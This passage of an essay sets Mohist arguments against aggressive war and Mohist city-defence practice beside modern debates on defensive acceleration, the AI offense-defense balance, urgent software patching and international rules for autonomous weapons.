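The comparison is fair for judging whether conquest is a good practice for states in general, but it is less likely to persuade a ruler who expects to be one of the four. For him the Mohists had the example of Zhi Bo, the most powerful minister in Jin, who destroyed two rival houses and then besieged a third. Two other houses realised that they would be next, so they joined the besieged house and destroyed Zhi Bo. Success can therefore be dangerous, because it frightens others into alliances. But this does not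 always happen in time, and Qin's rivals failed to stop it from conquering them all.

### Attack and punishment

Warlike rulers also pointed out that the sage kings had started wars. The Mohists reply in chapter 19 that these wars were punishment (*zhu*), not attack (*gong*), and that Heaven had ordered them. In their account, the sun rose at night and it rained blood for three days before Yu marched against the Miao tribes. Later, a red bird carrying a jade sceptre announced that the last Shang king would lose his empire.

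Any invader could call his war a punishment. Fraser, in *The Mozi and Just War Theory in Pre-Han Thought*, suggests the miracles were partly meant to prevent this, because a ruler could not claim Heaven's approval by citing a private revelation. Fraser also finds rough counterparts in the *Mozi* to the six conditions modern theorists usually set for going to war.

| Modern condition | Mohist counterpart |
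|---|---|
| Just cause | The target's ruler has massacred his people, attacked other states or insulted Heaven |
| Right intention | The war is for everyone's benefit, not the attacker's |
| Proper authority | Heaven gives its approval through public miracles |
| Probable success | Spirits promise victory |
| Last resort | A threatened state should try gifts, alliances and even submission first |
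| Proportionality | Nobody should punish a state that has already suffered enough |

The last condition comes from a conversation in chapter 49, which the Chinese Text Project gives in translation as *Lu's Question*. Lord Wen of Lu Yang wants to attack Zheng, whose people have murdered their rulers for three generations. Heaven has already sent Zheng three bad years, and he says he would only be helping Heaven punish it. Mo Di replies that when a father has beaten his unruly son, a neighbour has no business hitting the boy with a heavier stick and saying the father would approve. Fraser points out that without miracles, a state's misfortune is the only evidence of Heaven's anger, and that misfortune is already the punishment.

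Fraser concludes that the Mohist criteria almost never permit offensive war. The clearest exception would be an alliance of threatened states acting against a repeated aggressor, an idea Fraser develops from stories such as Zhi Bo's. Fraser concedes that the Mohists may have made it too hard to rescue people from a murderous government.

Rošker (2026), in *Mo Di in pacifistični humanizem univerzalne ljubezni* ("Mo Di and the pacifist humanism of universal love"), calls Mo Di a pacifist. The label fits his hatred of aggression but can mislead, because his followers did not refuse to fight.

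### Nine attacks and three hundred defenders

In chapter 50 of the *Mozi*, the large state of Chu is preparing to attack Song with siege engines built by Gongshu Ban, the craftsman who appears as Lu Ban in the *Liezi* story about the automaton. Mo Di walks for ten days and nights to stop the war. He asks the king what he would call a rich man who ignores his own fine carriage and steals his neighbour's broken cart. The king says such a man must be a kleptomaniac. He accepts that attacking Song would be much the same, but he still wants to go ahead because the engines are ready.

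Mo Di and Gongshu then act out the siege, using Mo Di's belt and a stick as models. Gongshu tries nine methods of attack, and Mo Di defeats them all. When Gongshu hints that he knows another way to win, Mo Di tells the king that Gongshu means to kill Mo Di. He says this would do no good, because his disciple Qin Huali and three hundred others are already on Song's walls with his equipment. The king calls off the invasion. *Mohist Anti-Militarism & Just War Theory* (O'Dwyer, 2022) contrasts this with the fate of Melos, a Greek island whose people could not talk Athens out of destroying them in 416 BCE.

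On his way home, Mo Di passes through Song in the rain, and a gatekeeper refuses him shelter. The people he saved do not know that he saved them. People who ask others to pay for prevention often face this difficulty.

The meeting may never have happened. Brooks (2007), in *The Technique of Defense (MZ 51-71)*, dates the chapter to about 250 BCE, long after Mo Di's death, and argues that the Mohists took over the art of city defence from an independent group led by Qin Huali in about 325 BCE. Dates for these chapters are uncertain, but if Brooks is right, the story is better evidence of the Mohists' hopes for defence than of its actual results.

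The last part of the *Mozi* contains the Mohists' defence manuals. Chinese Notes lists chapters on defence against ladders, flooding, tunnels and massed infantry assaults, and on flags and orders. O'Dwyer mentions giant crossbows on swivels and stone-throwing machines. Defence also hurt the people it was meant to protect. According to Brooks, defenders began to devastate their own countryside so that the enemy could not use it, and punished disobedient townspeople as brutally as attacking armies punished their own soldiers.

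The Mohists valued machines for their usefulness rather than their cleverness. In chapter 49 of the *Mozi*, Gongshu makes a wooden bird that stays in the air for three days. Mo Di tells him it is worth less than a linchpin, the peg that keeps a wheel on its axle. A carpenter can cut a linchpin in a moment, and it helps a cart carry a heavy load. Mo Di calls work skilful if it benefits people and clumsy if it does not.

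Gongshu is also proud of the hooks and rams he designed for Chu's warships, which trapped enemy boats or held them off. Mo Di answers that anyone Gongshu hooks will hook him back. Inventors should therefore ask both whether an invention is useful now and what will happen once rivals copy it. A linchpin usually does no harm when a rival copies it, although chariots need linchpins too.

### Defensive technology and AI

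Several modern writers support *differential development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects the idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who put as much emphasis on slowing down dangerous technologies as on speeding up protective ones. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts more emphasis on speeding up defence.

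Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls this approach defensive acceleration. It favours tools that make defending easier than attacking, such as air filters, vaccines that many laboratories can make, and secure software, and requires that they do not give a central authority more power. Buterin's historical models are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Asia where people long avoided state rule, rather than the castles of feudal lords.

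No advocate of defensive acceleration appears to cite the Mohists, so using them as a precedent is an inference. Wang comes closest to making the connection by interpreting the condemnation of aggression as a call for cybersecurity. O'Dwyer applies Mohist ideas to Ukraine's defence against Russia, not to AI.

The most useful part of the precedent is that the Mohists helped small states under threat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as an "international rescue organization" that sent experts to these states. AI companies could similarly give hospitals, water companies and small governments early access to their best security tools, along with people who know how to use them. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that although it is hard to stop every criminal from using AI, security professionals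 with equally good tools can repair flaws and fight off attacks.

### Where the comparison with walls fails

Many AI abilities, unlike a defensive wall, are as useful to attackers as to defenders. When a model finds a flaw in a bank's software, it does most of the work needed either to repair the flaw or to rob the bank. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) describes a wargame called *Mozi* that the Chinese military uses to train officers and AI agents. Mo Di used a wargame to prevent a war, but generals can also use wargames to plan invasions.

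Some abilities may favour attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI system that predicts the behaviour of proteins. Even a defender with a very good system might not find a cure for a poison that an attacker designed with a weaker one.

Defenders also have to protect everything that matters. In chapter 49, Mo Di mocks a man who shuts one gate out of a hundred and wonders how the thieves got in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive acceleration because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were ten kinds of catastrophic attack, and defenders had an independent 95% chance of being able to stop each kind, the chance that they could stop all ten would be only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but not against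 building it, since stopping nine kinds of attack is much better than stopping none.

Even walls can aid aggression, because a ruler who feels safe at home can send more soldiers abroad. *Beyond Defensive Technology* makes this point about bunkers, which might encourage their owner to start wars or provoke an enemy to attack before the bunkers are finished. In Chu, Mo Di avoided this last danger because his men were already in place when he revealed them.

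Mozi's success also depended on his audience. Gongshu was expert enough to see that he had lost, and the king was willing to listen and had an army to lose. A hacker may be anonymous, may know nothing about the defences and may lose only an afternoon if an attack fails. Demonstrating a good defence will not deter such a person, so the defence has to stop the attack itself.

### Whom the defences protect

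The best ancient objection to the Mohists is in *The Annals of Lü Buwei*, which scholars working for Qin's chief minister completed by 239 BCE. According to Fraser, they argued that attack and defence are the same activity and that only the justice of the cause matters. Someone who always helps the defender will end up protecting tyrants and will have to kill innocent soldiers to do it.

Fraser replies that people can tell attack from defence by their purposes, even when both sides use the same tactics. The Mohists also promised to defend only innocent states, so the objection does not apply to their position. The scholars' standard was far too loose, because their list of a bad ruler's crimes included heavy taxes and neglect of old institutions, and few governments in any age would be innocent of these. The standard also suited Qin, which was about to conquer the other states.

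The objection is stronger against defensive technology than against the Mohists, because the Mohists could choose whom to help and change their minds. Mo Di placed a disciple named Sheng Zhuo with a general who then invaded Lu three times. Sheng joined each invasion, and Mo Di had him recalled for putting his salary above what was right. A company that lets anyone download a security model cannot take it back if a dictator starts using it.

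Vaccines and software repairs are usually worth sharing even with a dictator's country, since withholding them would leave its people exposed as well. A system that reads everyone's messages to look for terrorists is not worth building, because it gives a tyrant new power over the people it is supposed to defend. Buterin's condition about central authority would rule out both that system and the harsh discipline in the Mohist manuals.

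### The rush to repair software

AI models now find software flaws quickly enough to change how organisations protect themselves. As the models find more flaws, organisations have to install more repairs, known as patches, and a hurried patch can break things. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The crash shows how much damage a poorly tested change can do, although the update did not repair a flaw found by AI.

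An invented example shows why organisations may hurry anyway. A hospital can install a patch today, with a 2% chance of losing its computers for one day, or first spend a week making sure the patch is safe. An attacker who used the flaw during that week would shut the computers down for ten days. The expected loss from installing the patch today is 0.02 days. If *p* is the chance of an attack that week, the expected loss from waiting is 10*p* days, so the hospital should install the patch today whenever *p* is above 0.2%.

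AI increases *p*, because attackers with a similar model may find the same flaw. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one. The hospital is therefore right to hurry, even though this will sometimes cause a failure. Software companies could reduce both risks by using AI to test their programs before selling them, much as the Mohists stationed men on Song's walls before the army set out.

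### Rules for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Governments have discussed international rules for such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and a formal group of government experts first met in 2017. Governments have disagreed about whether to make the rules legally binding, which the United States and Russia have both resisted.

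A simple ban on all autonomous weapons would also ban systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a city. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, notes that militaries have mostly used autonomy for this kind of close defence, although they could add it to almost any weapon. A rule that allowed autonomous weapons "for defence" would be too weak, because governments would justify their invasions as Lord Wen justified his. Limits that outsiders can check would be better, such as allowing a system to fire only at incoming missiles and only over the territory of the state that owns it.

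Autonomous weapons also weaken the Mohists' appeal to self-interest. Most of the losses described in chapter 18 fall on the attacker's own people, who die on the road or miss the harvest. A ruler who could send machines would avoid many of these losses, and might expect to lose little in a war of conquest. Machines would not affect the argument of chapter 17, which depends on the harm to the victims.

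In another conversation in chapter 49, Mo Di asks the lord of Qi to imagine testing a sword on several men's necks. The lord agrees that the sword is sharp, but says that the curse for the killing falls on whoever tried it. Mo Di then asks who will bear the curse for destroying a state and slaughtering its people. After some thought, the lord admits that he will. With an autonomous weapon, the programmer, the officer who launched it and the minister who ordered the attack could each blame one of the others. International rules should therefore require governments to name, before each use, a person who will answer for what the weapon does.
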